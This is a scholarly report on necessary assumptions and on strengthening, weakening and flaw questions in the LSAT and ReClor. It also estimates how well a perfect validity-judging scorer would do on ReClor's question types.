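Plumer (2016), in *Presumptions, Assumptions, and Presuppositions of Ordinary Arguments*, turns this into a practical test by asking whether N must be true if the argument is fully cogent as it stands.

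Plumer calls an argument cogent if someone who accepts its premises can properly infer that its conclusion is true. A deductive argument must be valid to be cogent. The standard for other arguments is lower, so a cogent one can have true premises and a false conclusion. Validity isn't always enough for cogency, because an argument that uses its own conclusion as a premise is valid but begs the question. Plumer says little more about what makes an argument cogent, since that is the subject of logic as a whole.

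Strict validity can't be the standard, even for deductive arguments. If an argument needs N as a premise to be valid, it is invalid without N, whether or not N is true. The argument without N could then never be cogent, so every claim would pass the test, including irrelevant ones. Plumer's reading of the criterion avoids this by treating N as an "inference license", a fact that can justify the step from premises to conclusion without being a premise. But then an argument's cogency can depend on facts about the world that its premises leave out, which deductive validity never does.

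The criterion also admits too many claims. The claim that at least one inference is justified meets it for any argument, so Plumer excludes claims that all reasoning presupposes. Plumer also excludes anything that a premise or the conclusion implies by itself. Every claim would meet the criterion for a hopelessly bad argument, because such an argument could not be cogent whatever the facts were. People who look for an argument's necessary assumptions must therefore first decide, charitably, that the argument is worth completing.

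### Three items from the LSAT

Plumer applies the criterion to three real items. The first passage, from June 1991, says that a railroad that combines commuter and freight service serves neither group of customers well. It concludes that a railroad must concentrate exclusively on one of these markets if it is going to be a successful business. The official answer is that a railroad won't be successful unless it serves its customers well. For any railroad, let S mean that it is successful, W that it serves its customers well, and E that it concentrates exclusively on one market:

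- Premise: if W, then E.
- Assumption: if S, then W.
- Conclusion: if S, then E.

The assumption makes the argument valid, so it is sufficient. Plumer says that it is also necessary, because if it were false, poor service would not be evidence about whether a railroad will succeed. Yet the premise and conclusion together don't entail it. They could both be true and the assumption false if every railroad that combined the two services failed, while one freight-only railroad treated its customers badly and prospered because they had no other way to ship their goods.

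Another item from the same exam shows the reverse. The passage's conclusion is that it is more important to criticise democracies that violate human rights than dictatorships that commit more violent violations. One stated reason is that violations by governments that represent the will of the people are more reprehensible than those by dictators. Test takers must identify a proper inference, and the correct answer is that some human rights violations are more reprehensible than other, more violent ones. This follows from the conclusion and the stated reason together. But it isn't an assumption of the argument, because adding it would neither connect the reason to the conclusion nor otherwise improve the argument.

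The third passage, from February 1992, is about pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has schizophrenia. Certain areas of that twin's brain are smaller than the same areas in the other twin's. There are no such differences when neither twin has the illness. Another premise is that the twins' brains are genetically identical. The conclusion is that this discovery is "definitive evidence" that damage to the physical structure of the brain causes schizophrenia. The required assumption is that neither schizophrenia nor its medication makes those areas smaller.

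Plumer reads this argument as an inference to the best explanation. The assumption rules out two rival explanations, that schizophrenia shrinks the brain and that the treatment does, but the argument still isn't valid because other explanations remain. For example, a chemical imbalance could cause schizophrenia and separately shrink parts of the brain, in which case damage to the brain's structure wouldn't be the cause of the illness.

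Whether the premises and conclusion entail the assumption depends on how one reads the conclusion. Plumer takes the damage and the smallness to be different things. Damage could then cause schizophrenia, and schizophrenia could shrink the brain, so the passage's statements could all be true and the assumption false. But if the smallness *is* the damage, the conclusion is that the smallness causes schizophrenia, which implies that schizophrenia doesn't cause the smallness. On that reading Plumer would no longer count the official answer as an assumption. Similarly, Plumer treats the words "definitive evidence" as a signal that a conclusion is coming, but someone who took them as part of the conclusion could say that it already excludes the rival explanations.

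Plumer also has to decide which rival explanations matter. The argument would fail if aliens had shrunk the patients' brains with a ray gun, but Plumer denies that the argument assumes they didn't, on the grounds that it is about science, not science fiction, and that a list of every conceivable alternative would never end. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but entailment can't determine which explanations are worth considering, so drawing it takes judgement.

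The table shows the results of two entailment tests on these three options and on two from the item about the lake. The last row shows one of LSAC's wrong options.

| Option | Does adding it make the argument valid? | Do the premises and conclusion entail it? | Is it a necessary assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A railroad must serve its customers well to succeed. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Some human rights violations are worse than more violent ones. | No | Yes | No |
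| Neither schizophrenia nor its medication causes the smallness. | No | Depends on the reading | Yes |
| The bones were in the sediments by the time the lake dried up. | No | No | Yes |
| The lake contained fish that the ancestors could have eaten. | No | No | No |

The claim about the bones doesn't make the argument valid, because much older bones could have washed into the lake. The premises and conclusion don't entail the claim either, because human ancestors could have lived there at the right time even if these bones arrived later. The claim about fish also fails both tests but, unlike the claim about the bones, it isn't an assumption. So no rule that uses only these two tests can pick out the necessary assumptions.

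### The negation test

Exam coaches teach a different method. LSAT Blog's *Negation and Necessary Assumption Questions* tells candidates to negate each option and choose the one whose negation makes the argument fail. The negation must be the logical opposite rather than the other extreme, so "All people are standing" becomes "Not all people are standing", not "No people are standing".

LSAT Blog's claim that negating the correct option makes the argument invalid can't literally describe how the test works, because most ordinary arguments are invalid to begin with. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of a sample of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7% of a sample from radio phone-in programmes. The argument about the lake is invalid whether the bones arrived early or late, but its strength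 depends on when they arrived.

The test makes sense if the negated option is meant to be a defeater. The claim that the bones arrived after the lake dried up is an undercutting defeater, because it removes their support for the conclusion without giving any reason to think that human ancestors weren't there earlier. A negated assumption can also be a rebutting defeater. A ReClor passage argues that farmers who clear land by burning will eventually eradicate tropical forests for good. It assumes that the forests don't regenerate well enough to restore themselves. If they do, that is a reason to think the conclusion is false. So the coaches teach a test of strength, which a validity scorer can't carry out.

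LSAT Blog also says that necessary assumption questions are a kind of "must be true" question. This is right only if candidates suppose both that the argument's statements are true and that the argument works, which is essentially Plumer's test. Candidates need the second supposition in the railroad item because the passage's statements alone don't entail the answer.

The negation test can also pick out the wrong claims. If no human rights violation is worse than a more violent one, the argument about democracies fails, but only because one of its statements must then be false. Plumer thinks it would be unfair to use such claims as wrong options in assumption questions, because the everyday notion of an assumption is too vague to exclude them. Candidates can rely on the test partly because exam writers avoid the cases where it gives the wrong answer.

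Some critical thinking textbooks teach a stricter version. Gardner and Johnson (2015), in *Teaching the Pursuit of Assumptions*, criticised the way these books teach students to find missing assumptions, and Miller (2019), in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, worked out which claims the stricter test lets through. Let A be the stated premises, C the conclusion, B the proposed assumption, and ¬ "not". In its fullest form, the test requires all of the following:

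- A and B together entail C.
- B alone does not entail C.
- A and ¬B together entail ¬C.
- ¬B alone does not entail ¬C.

Exam coaches ask only whether the conclusion loses its support when the assumption is false, but the textbooks require the conclusion to be *false* in that case. The textbooks' requirement is equivalent to requiring A and C together to entail B, the test in the third column of the table. The official answers about the railroad and the lake both fail this test.

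The textbook test also accepts far too many claims. Together, its requirements mean that if the premises are true, B must be true when C is true and false when C is false. Miller proves that, except in extreme cases, more than one statement satisfies them all. For the argument "Tim and Harry are jogging together, so they are friends", one statement that passes is "Tim and Harry are jogging together if and only if they are friends". Miller's method also produces a statement that nobody would say the argument assumes: "Either they are jogging together and are friends, or they are not jogging together, are not friends, and it is raining". Almost any unrelated claim could replace the rain.

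### Could a narrower assumption do the same job?

Plumer replies to Ennis that the argument is still invalid after someone adds the narrower claim that all dogs whose names begin with M are animals. The premise is only that Mike is a dog, not that his name begins with M. More generally, nothing in the argument sets Mike apart from other dogs, so whatever it shows about Mike it shows about any dog. Geometers reason the same way when they prove something about a triangle ABC, using only the fact that it is a triangle, and conclude that it holds for all triangles.

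Plumer gives a similar answer to a puzzle of Govier's. Govier asked whether "Abortion is wrong because it's killing" assumes that all killing is wrong, that most killing is wrong, or only that killing something unborn is wrong, and could see no way of telling. Plumer says the argument assumes that all killing is wrong, because otherwise it would be irrelevant to object that killing a murderous intruder in self-defence doesn't seem wrong. People do object to arguments in this way, and the objection seems fair.

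Burke's discussion of general and narrow premises suggests a reply. Suppose a critic refutes the general claim but not a narrower one that would also complete the argument. If the aim is to find the best argument that the stated premises allow, Burke says, we should switch to the narrower claim and ask what reason there is to believe it. There may be none, which would be a serious weakness, but a different one from depending on a claim known to be false.

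The railroad item has a narrower alternative of this kind, namely that a railroad that *offers both services* won't be successful unless it serves its customers well. This makes the argument valid, and the prosperous freight-only railroad is no counterexample to it. The reply about Mike's name doesn't work here, because the argument separates railroads that offer both services from those that don't. Plumer could refuse to call the narrower claim an assumption, since the conclusion already implies it, but that wouldn't show that the argument needs the broader one. The official answer is the most natural way to complete the argument but not the only way, so Norris and Ennis seem to be right about this item, at least if "necessary" means strictly necessary.

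The narrowest alternative is Ennis's minimal claim, the same bare conditional that deductivists use as a last resort. Burke points out that every other claim that would make the argument valid entails this one, so none can be more plausible. Plumer answers that if this were always the missing assumption, every incomplete argument would have the same structure, but people recognise many different patterns in ordinary reasoning. In *The non-existence of "inference claims"*, Plumer accepts that arguers are committed to this conditional, but denies that believing it makes it one of their premises.

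### How well the questions work in practice

Plumer also used the results of LSAC's trials of new questions in the unscored section, a kind of evidence philosophers rarely have. If necessary assumptions don't exist, questions about them should confuse good candidates and perform worse in these trials than other questions. Plumer compared four types of question that LSAC tried between June 1991 and February 1996. A minority of the assumption questions asked for sufficient rather than necessary assumptions, and the evidence questions asked how new information affects an argument.

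| Type | Rejected for content | Rejected on statistical grounds | Statistically marginal | Number tried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 24% | 8% | 13% | 350 |
| Assumption | 18% | 6% | 16% | 288 |
| Flaw | 18% | 7% | 13% | 271 |
| Evidence | 18% | 5% | 9% | 388 |

The statistical checks include how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. When reviewers rejected a question's content, it was usually because more than one option was defensible, or none was. Assumption questions did about as well as the others in both the statistical checks and the content review, although they had the largest share of marginal cases. Inference questions, where entailment is supposed to settle the answer, had the most rejections for content.

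Candidates can also challenge a question, and the challenge can go to a panel of outside experts. If the panel rules against LSAC, LSAC must rescore the test. Plumer argues that LSAC would have a strong incentive to drop necessary assumption questions if candidates challenged them unusually often, but LSAC still uses them. In one case, a philosopher on the panel defended the official answer, arguing that it was the only option that would undercut the argument if it were false.

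This is good evidence that the answer key is reliable, but much weaker evidence that the official answers are strictly necessary, because a question works well as long as one option is clearly better than the other four. Norris and Ennis could accept all of Plumer's figures and still say that the railroad argument could rest on another assumption that the exam writers left out of the options.

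## Questions about strengthening, weakening and flaws

Many exam passages contain a plainly invalid argument. Test takers have to judge how a new fact would change the argument's strength, or say what is wrong with the argument, and noticing that it is invalid isn't enough to do either. Related questions present a puzzle to explain instead of an argument. Together, these questions make up about 45% of ReClor's test set, going by the shares that Yu and colleagues report. Flaw questions are the largest group (11.7%, plus 3.1% that ask for a second argument with the same flaw), followed by weakening (11.3%), strengthening (9.4%) and explaining (8.4%). Another 1.3% ask what it would be useful to find out.

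### Strengthening

Let A be an argument's premises taken together, C its conclusion and O one of the options. The option strengthens the argument if the conclusion is more probable given the premises and the option than given the premises alone:

Pr(C | A, O) > Pr(C | A).

It weakens the argument if the inequality is reversed. These questions usually include the words "if true", so the test taker should accept each option for the sake of the question, however unlikely it seems.

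Take a causal argument based on the headlights item: drivers who choose to use headlights at all times have fewer collisions than other drivers, so using headlights in good visibility prevents collisions. Suppose a reader gives this conclusion a probability of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An option then adds that drivers who took up the habit had fewer collisions afterwards than before. The reader thinks this is twice as likely if headlights prevent collisions as it is if they don't, say 0.6 against 0.3. (It could happen even if headlights did nothing, because the same drivers might have become more careful at the same time.) Bayes' theorem multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

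Pr(C | A, O) / Pr(not C | A, O) = 1.5 × (0.6 / 0.3) = 3.

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 0.75, so the option raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.75. The argument is still invalid, because the drivers could have become more careful while the headlights did nothing. A perfect validity judge, an imagined scorer that always assesses validity correctly and doesn't measure strength, would give the argument the same low score with or without the option. The option would raise the probability to 1 only if it had no chance of being true when the conclusion was false. A sufficient assumption meets that standard, but most correct answers to strengthening questions don't.

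The numbers 0.6 and 0.3 are invented, and nobody could defend them as exactly right, but test takers don't need exact numbers. All the options bear on the same conclusion, which starts from the same probability, so the one that "most strengthens" the argument is the one with the highest ratio. The options rank in the same order whether strengthening means the difference between the new and old probabilities or the ratio between them.

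One of LSAC's items shows that the ratio has to take the premises into account. According to current theory, the passage reads, a supernova as large as the one seen in 1987 always leaves a neutron star behind. The conclusion is that the theory is wrong, because very sensitive instruments have found no sign of this star. The correct option is that sensitive instruments have detected neutron stars much farther away. On its own, that fact has no bearing on whether the 1987 supernova left a star. It strengthens the argument by making it less likely that the star exists but is out of range.

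A small model illustrates this. Suppose that, before the search, the star was as likely to be there as not, and the instruments were as likely to be able to reach that far as not. If the star is there and the instruments can reach that far, they find it two times in three.

- If there is no star, the search is certain to find nothing.
- If there is a star, the search finds nothing with probability ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 = ⅔.
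- So a failed search raises the odds that there is no star from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60.
- If the instruments can reach that far, a search for a real star would fail only one time in three. The odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

Before the search, the option was equally likely whether or not the star existed. After a failed search, it is twice as likely if there is no star as if there is one, the same ratio as in the headlights example.

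Some strengthening options bring an argument very close to validity. A ReClor passage claims that financial success does not guarantee happiness, because only a third of the survey respondents who claimed to be financially successful said they were happy. The correct option is that most of those who claimed success really were successful. If more than half of the group was successful and two-thirds of it did not say they were happy, at least one successful person did not say they were happy. The only remaining gap is between not saying one is happy and not being happy. A strict validity scorer would give the option no credit for closing the gap between claiming success and being successful.

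### Weakening

The passage and its correct option weaken the headlights argument in different ways. According to the passage, laws that make headlights compulsory at all times do not reduce the number of collisions. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that headlights don't prevent collisions. If this result is four times as likely when headlights do nothing as when they prevent collisions, the odds that they prevent collisions fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and the probability from 0.60 to about 0.27.

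The correct option, that only very careful drivers use headlights when no law requires it, is an undercutting defeater. Careful drivers would have fewer collisions whether or not headlights helped, so their record no longer gives much reason to believe that headlights prevent collisions. But the option gives no reason to think headlights are useless. An undercutting defeater that removes all of an argument's support returns the conclusion to the probability it had before the argument was given, while a rebutting defeater can take it lower. In the supernova model, news that the instruments could *not* reach that far would make the failed search uninformative, and the probability would go back from 0.60 to 0.50.

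In its explanations, LSAC counts evidence against a conclusion as weakening the argument, even when the evidence doesn't affect how well the premises support the conclusion. One wrong option in the supernova item is that current theory correctly predicts several important features of the 1987 supernova. LSAC says that this supports the theory and so, if anything, weakens the argument against it.

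A third way to attack an argument is to challenge a premise. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, call this undermining, and it works even against valid arguments. A ReClor item about DNA fingerprinting comes close to it. Supporters of the technique claim that a match by chance is astronomically unlikely, and their calculation assumes that a person's genetic characteristics are independent. The correct option is that the population contains subgroups in which people share certain sets of characteristics. Suppose a pattern has five characteristics, each found in one person in ten. One person in 100,000 has all five if the characteristics are independent, but one in ten does if the same people have all of them. The multiplication is correct given the assumption of independence, so a scorer that checked only whether the result followed from the assumptions would find no error.

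The few questions about what to investigate combine strengthening with weakening. In one, George concludes that global warming has already begun because his area had a month of springlike weather last winter and the leaves turned three weeks late. The most relevant thing to find out is whether unusually warm weather has become more frequent elsewhere. One answer would strengthen George's argument and the other would weaken it. Any useful question has both kinds of answer, because the conclusion's probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely the answers are, must average to its present probability. In the supernova model, after the failed search, there is a 40% chance that the instruments can reach that far. The conclusion's probability is 0.75 if they can and 0.50 if they can't, and its present probability is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60.

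### Explaining a puzzle

"Explain or resolve" questions give facts that seem to conflict and ask which option best accounts for them. This is abduction, except that the test taker supposes each option is true and judges how well it would explain the facts, rather than inferring that it is true. The test taker also runs little risk of choosing the best of a bad lot, since the exam's writers include a good explanation among the options.

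In the headlights item, the correct option has to explain both why drivers who choose to use headlights have fewer collisions and why making everyone use them does not reduce collisions. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 drivers are very careful and use headlights by choice, and that 2% of them have a collision in a year, compared with 4% of the 750 who drive without headlights. That makes 5 collisions among the careful drivers and 30 among the others. A law that makes everyone use headlights does not change how carefully anyone drives, so there are still 35 collisions.

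The wrong option that most test takers chose was that the places with compulsory headlights are those where daytime visibility is often poor. LSAC objects that headlights should do more good in such places, and that the option doesn't explain the difference between drivers where headlights are optional. The first objection is questionable, because most drivers would already have their headlights on where visibility is often poor, so a law might change little. But the second is enough to reject the option, since the careful-drivers option explains both facts and the visibility option explains at most one. Another wrong option, that the law is not especially difficult to enforce, makes the puzzle harder because it counts against poor enforcement as a possible explanation.

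This question contains no argument for a validity scorer to check, so an experimenter would have to construct one, perhaps with the option as a premise and the failure of the laws as the conclusion. Even the correct option doesn't make that argument valid, because headlights might prevent collisions even if only careful drivers choose to use them, in which case the laws would work. All four options would get a low score.

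Answering a second ReClor item depends largely on comparing explanations. A resort planted hundreds of fruit trees to attract birds that would eat its mosquitoes. The birds came and ate many mosquitoes, but the planting had the opposite of its intended effect. The correct option is that the birds ate many more of the insects that prey on mosquitoes than mosquitoes themselves. Another option is that mosquito populations tend to rise and fall in cycles. A cycle could explain an increase in mosquitoes, but according to the passage the planting caused the increase, and a cycle doesn't explain that.

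### Strengtheners and weakeners outside the exams

In 2020, Rachel Rudinger and colleagues released δ-NLI, a dataset about the same two relations in much simpler texts. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and an update. Crowdworkers wrote the updates, with instructions to make the hypothesis either more or less likely. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), the premise is that a group of people is sitting around a rectangular table, and the hypothesis is that they are having a work meeting. The update that they are in a conference room is a strengthener, and the update that they are toddlers is a weakener. The premises and hypotheses came from three older datasets, about image captions, everyday events and social norms.

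The definitions are close to the probability definition above but use a person's judgment instead of a number. *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* (2025) defines an update as a weakener if a human would most likely find the hypothesis less likely after learning it, and does not allow any update to contradict the premise. The items also have a similar starting point to the exam passages. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) explains that the task applies to "neutral" hypotheses, which the premise neither entails nor contradicts.

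In *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) used a model trained on entailment to judge whether updates strengthened or weakened a hypothesis. They added each update to the premise and counted the model's "entailment" label as strengthener and its "contradiction" label as weakener. This gave the right answer 64% of the time, on a task with only two labels. Brahman and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the fact that a weakener makes a hypothesis less likely but not necessarily unlikely. An update that lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.7 is a weakener, though the hypothesis is still probably true. In the model's training data, "entailment" meant roughly that a reader would infer that the hypothesis was most likely true, so the model was not scoring strict validity. A strict scorer would have even less basis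 for choosing a label, since most updates neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

δ-NLI is easier than the exams in a few respects. Its labels give the direction of a change but not its size, and Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that they therefore can't show whether a model changes its probabilities by the right amount. An exam question that asks which option "most" strengthens an argument can require a comparison of sizes. Many wrong exam options are also irrelevant, and δ-NLI has no label for irrelevance. Some labels can be guessed from the update alone, and a model that saw neither the premise nor the hypothesis beat always choosing the more common label by 15 percentage points. GPT-4o later reached 92.6% on the image-caption part, above the human accuracy that Rudinger and colleagues reported, so the dataset now matters mostly as the origin of later ones.

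Some of its successors changed the kind of premise. *Defeasible Visual Entailment* (2024) replaced the captions with the photographs they describe, and a 2025 dataset did something similar with video clips. Others replaced the crowdworkers with programs. In *LogicNMR*, Xiu, Xiao and Liu (2022) objected that δ-NLI mixes defeasible reasoning with common sense. For example, a model has to know when people wear pyjamas to see that an old man's pyjamas make it less likely that he is working. Their own items include every rule and its exceptions, as in "If someone is dynamic then he is cute, unless he is petite", and then add five new facts one at a time. After each fact, a solver works out whether a given claim is true, false or undecided.

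Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, generate longer conversations of this kind about things with made-up names. In one part of the dataset, the model has to say after each new fact whether the hypothesis still follows and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. Asking both questions is useful because several models recognised that a fact weakened the hypothesis but did not change their answer about whether it followed. ArgGYM has twelve tasks, including finding what defeated a claim and building a counterargument.

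These programs give defeasible reasoning the main advantage of a formal-logic corpus, which is that no person has to supply the labels. But the labels are correct only relative to the chosen rules. ArgGYM uses four combinations of rules for deciding which of two conflicting arguments wins, and it has to specify which combination applies. The labels also sort claims into a few classes and don't measure how strongly the premises support them. The items in LogicNMR also state their exceptions, unlike the headlights passage, which doesn't mention careful driving.

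### Three tasks in a flaw question

A question about a flaw can require a test taker to do three things:

- detect that the premises don't entail the conclusion
- name the defect
- decide whether the defect matters by ordinary standards.

A validity scorer can do only the first. In ReClor's item about the purpose of laws, the passage makes a formal error when it infers that there is no basis for criticising laws unless their purpose is to make people happy. A counterexample is easy to find. Laws might exist to keep order, and people could criticise them for failing to. So the argument is invalid, and a good scorer would detect that. The test taker must then choose among four descriptions of what the argument does:

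- It takes a sufficient condition for a necessary one.
- It draws a conclusion about how the world is from claims about how it should be.
- It infers a cause from a mere correlation.
- It uses a term in one sense in a premise and in another sense in the conclusion.

Each of these defects makes an argument invalid. An argument with the second, third or fourth defect would get the same low score as this one, so the score doesn't rule out any of the options. To choose the first, a test taker has to compare the descriptions with the passage and notice, for instance, that the passage doesn't mention a correlation.

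The third description also shows why the last task is separate. Inferring a cause from a correlation is a poor argument in the headlights case because the drivers chose whether to use headlights. Suppose researchers had instead randomly assigned several thousand drivers to use headlights or not, and the drivers with headlights had fewer collisions. The inference would have the same form and would still be invalid, since chance could have put the more careful drivers in one group, but it would be a strong argument. The two arguments differ in strength because of how the groups were formed, which a label based on form doesn't capture.

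LSAC makes this distinction in its own explanation of an item about the painter Vittore Carpaccio. The item's argument is that a newly discovered Venetian painting is probably by Carpaccio because it contains sumptuous reds, as most of his paintings do. Test takers must find the argument with the most similar flaw. The correct answer is that a painting in tempera is probably early Florentine because most early Florentine paintings were in tempera. The flaw in both is to confuse the share of a painter's or school's works that have a feature with the share of works with that feature that are by that painter or school. If Carpaccio made 50 paintings, 40 of them with sumptuous reds, and other Venetians made 200 more with such reds, only one in six of the paintings with these reds is by Carpaccio.

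Three of the other options are arguments like this one: patrons commissioned most Renaissance works of art, so a certain one was probably commissioned by a patron. LSAC says these arguments are not flawed, because their "premises, if true, provide good evidence" for their conclusions. If "probably" only marks the speaker's caution and isn't part of the conclusion, all three are deductively invalid. A scorer that treated every invalid argument as flawed would therefore misjudge three of the five options.

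Test takers also have to reject descriptions of an argument that are accurate but don't identify its flaw. One ReClor passage, which uses the Bay of Fundy as its example, says that only the gravity of the sun and moon induces tides, and concludes that gravity alone must explain the size of tidal ranges. The flaw is ignoring that the conditions in which gravity acts could also affect the size. Two of the wrong options correctly state that the argument gives only one example of a tidal range and that it doesn't separate the sun's effect from the moon's, but neither point is the flaw in the reasoning.

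In another item, a reader who misses one verb will miss the flaw. A museum's guard *maintains* that the thieves did not enter at or above ground level, and the passage concludes that they must have entered from below. The matching option likewise accepts what a store's competitors say about its losses. If the passage stated the guard's claim as fact, and the thieves did enter the museum, the conclusion would follow. But the passage only assumes that the guard is right, and that assumption is weaker the less reliable the guard is.

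### Could a scorer find the failing step?

A defender of validity scorers could reply that a scorer can judge individual steps as well as the whole argument. FoVer's training data, for example, marks which steps of a solution contain errors. If a scorer could identify the faulty step, a language model could compare it with the answer options and choose the description that fits.

This could help with the item about laws. The step from "if happiness, then a basis for criticism" to "if not happiness, then no basis" has a recognisable form, so a model given only that step could easily match it to the first description. The scorer would also mark the passage's last step, which concludes that laws are legitimate simply because they are the laws, on the grounds that there is no basis for evaluating them. That step fails too, since laws that nobody can evaluate might have no legitimacy at all. None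 of the four options describes this second error, so the model would have to identify which of the two steps the question is about, but that is still easier than starting with the whole passage.

Identifying the step that fails helps much less when an argument has only one step. The headlights argument goes straight from a difference in collisions to a cause, so knowing that this step fails adds nothing to knowing that the argument is invalid. In a longer argument, a strict scorer would flag the reasonable defeasible steps along with the bad ones. One ArgGYM task is closer to what flaw questions need, because the model has to identify both where the support for a claim fails and which defeaters are responsible. But the material given to the model includes the defeaters, whereas a person who criticises the headlights argument has to think of careful drivers without being prompted.

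Sometimes an answer option contains the defeater. In another LSAC item, a political scientist argues that democracy does not promote political freedom, because some democracies ended in oppression and some despotisms allowed a great deal of freedom. The correct option is that the political scientist overlooks the possibility that democracy promotes freedom without being necessary or sufficient for it. An experimenter could remove the words about overlooking a possibility, use the rest as a premise, and ask the scorer whether it entails that the political scientist's conclusion is false, which it does. A wrong option, that more freedom might make a society more democratic, correctly fails this test.

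The method works here because the possibility contradicts the conclusion. An option saying that the headlights argument overlooks the possibility that only careful drivers choose to use headlights would describe the flaw just as well. But it would fail the test, because that possibility could be true even if headlights do prevent collisions.

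## What a perfect judge of validity would score

If entailment settled only the implication and sufficient assumption questions, a perfect validity judge would get about 31% of ReClor's test questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. A more generous count of the questions that entailment settles raises the judge's score to about 40%. These figures are this report's own calculation, based on the analysis of question types above and the share of each type among the 1,000 test questions, which Yu and colleagues labelled by hand.

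The calculation is for option insertion. It assumes that the experimenter knows each question's type and inserts the options as premises or conclusions accordingly. When options tie for the highest score, the judge picks one of them at random.

### Which types entailment settles

| Question type | Share of test set | Does entailment settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | 4.6% | Yes |
| Sufficient assumption | 3.0% | Yes |
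| Necessary assumption | 11.4% | Partly |
| Principle | 6.5% | Partly |
| Most strongly supported | 5.6% | Partly |
| Conclusion or main point | 3.6% | Partly |
| Match the structure | 3.0% | Partly |
| Dispute | 3.0% | Partly |
| Identify a flaw | 11.7% | No |
| Weaken | 11.3% | No |
| Strengthen | 9.4% | No |
| Explain or resolve | 8.4% | No |
| Others | 7.3% | No |
| Technique | 3.6% | No |
| Role of a statement | 3.2% | No |
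| Match flaws | 3.1% | No |
| Evaluation | 1.3% | No |

"Partly" means that entailment picks out the correct option on some questions of that type, or at least rules out some wrong ones. In ReClor's sample dispute item, Raphaela says that no government has the right to redistribute resources via taxation. Edward replies that governments do have this right, insofar as they let people leave. The correct option is that they disagree about whether any government that permits emigration has the right to redistribute. Edward's statement entails that any such government has this right, and Raphaela's entails that this is false, as long as at least one government permits emigration. The judge could find this option if the experimenter scored every option against each speaker's statements.

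Checking entailment is also enough to answer the sample match-the-structure item. The passage calls an idea absurd and rewords it to show why. In the correct option, the idea is that any driver who is not arrested does not break the law, and the rewording is that every driver who breaks the law gets arrested. These are equivalent, whereas the rewording in every other option changes the meaning. But checking validity would not help with a question whose options were all valid arguments with different structures.

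In the main point item, the passage concludes that whether faithfulness is a virtue depends partly on its object. One wrong option repeats a premise, that virtues are by definition praiseworthy. The passage states both, so it entails both, and the judge can't tell which is the conclusion. Some principle questions ask for a general rule that would justify the argument, much as a sufficient assumption would. Others ask for an analogy. In ReClor's sample, elaborate screensavers can cost a company more in employee time than they save, and the matching option is a hotel security system that can lose more in goodwill than it saves by preventing thefts. Neither statement entails the other.

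### The calculation

Let S be the percentage of questions that entailment settles. The judge gets all of these right and a quarter of the rest:

accuracy = S + 0.25 × (100 − S) = 25 + 0.75 × S

| Types counted as fully settled | S | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implication and sufficient assumption | 7.6 | 30.7% |
| Also necessary assumption | 19.0 | 39.3% |
| Also most strongly supported and match the structure | 27.6 | 45.7% |
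| Also dispute, main point and principle | 40.7 | 55.5% |

Even the score in the last row, which counts every "partly" as a "yes", is below the 63% that ten graduate students averaged on a sample of the test questions. On 1,000 questions, luck in guessing would typically move the first row's score of 30.7% by a little over one percentage point, so an experimenter could still distinguish it from chance.

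A model can score higher than this without being given the argument. Yu and colleagues trained five language models on only the answer options from ReClor's training questions, and these models scored between 41.7% and 43.2% on the test set. Correct options differ slightly from wrong ones. For example, they are about one word longer on average. A scorer trained only on formal logic could not have learned such patterns, but one also trained on exam questions could outscore the perfect judge without being good at judging validity.

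### How far the assumptions could be wrong

The second row of the table assumes that the correct answer to every necessary assumption question makes the argument valid. Of the four necessary assumptions discussed earlier, only the one about railroads does. If that one-in-four rate held in general, the judge would get 44% of these questions right, and its overall score would rise from 30.7% to 32.8%.

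A wrong option could also make the argument valid by assuming more than the argument needs. Suppose the item about the lake offered the option "Every bone in the sediments of a dried-up lake comes from an animal that lived beside the lake while it existed." This would make the argument valid, so the judge would prefer it to the official answer. But the argument doesn't need it, because it makes no claim about other lakes. Let p be the fraction of necessary assumption questions where only the correct option makes the argument valid, and q the fraction where only one wrong option does. If all options tie on the remaining questions, the judge's accuracy on this type is

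p + (1 − p − q) / 4,

which is below 25% whenever q is more than three times p. With p at zero and q at one in five, it is 20%. This would lower the overall score by only 0.6 points, but it would be visible in a breakdown by type.

On strengthening questions, an option that makes the argument valid is almost certain to be correct, since no other option could strengthen the argument more. The exception is an option that contradicts the passage, because contradictory premises entail everything. The judge could also find a weakening option that entails that the conclusion is false, and a few flaw questions allow a similar check. If one in ten questions of these three types worked this way, the judge would gain 2.4 points. But on some implication questions, like the one about the Quebec Bridge, the passage doesn't strictly entail the correct answer. If a quarter of implication questions were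 like this, the judge would lose 0.9 points.

Together, these adjustments put the overall score between about 29% and 35%. Counting dispute and match-the-structure questions as fully settled raises the upper end to about 40%.

### What a trained scorer's middling scores mean

A trained scorer gives each argument a number between 0 and 1, so it rarely gives two arguments exactly the same score. On most exam questions, all the options leave the argument invalid, so its answer depends on how it happens to rank invalid arguments.

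FoVer, the scorer described in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, learns from steps with a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. Training adjusts the score r to reduce the standard loss for such labels:

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

If a fraction p of the steps the model can't tell apart are correct, the average loss is lowest when the score r equals p. A score of 0.3 therefore means that about three in ten steps like this one are valid, not that the premises give the conclusion a probability of 0.3. If the scorer could always recognise validity, every invalid step would get 0. Middling scores reflect the scorer's uncertainty about validity, but they can still determine which solution is chosen. FoVer scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step and chooses the solution with the highest score, so when every solution has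 a bad step, it chooses the one whose worst step has the highest score.

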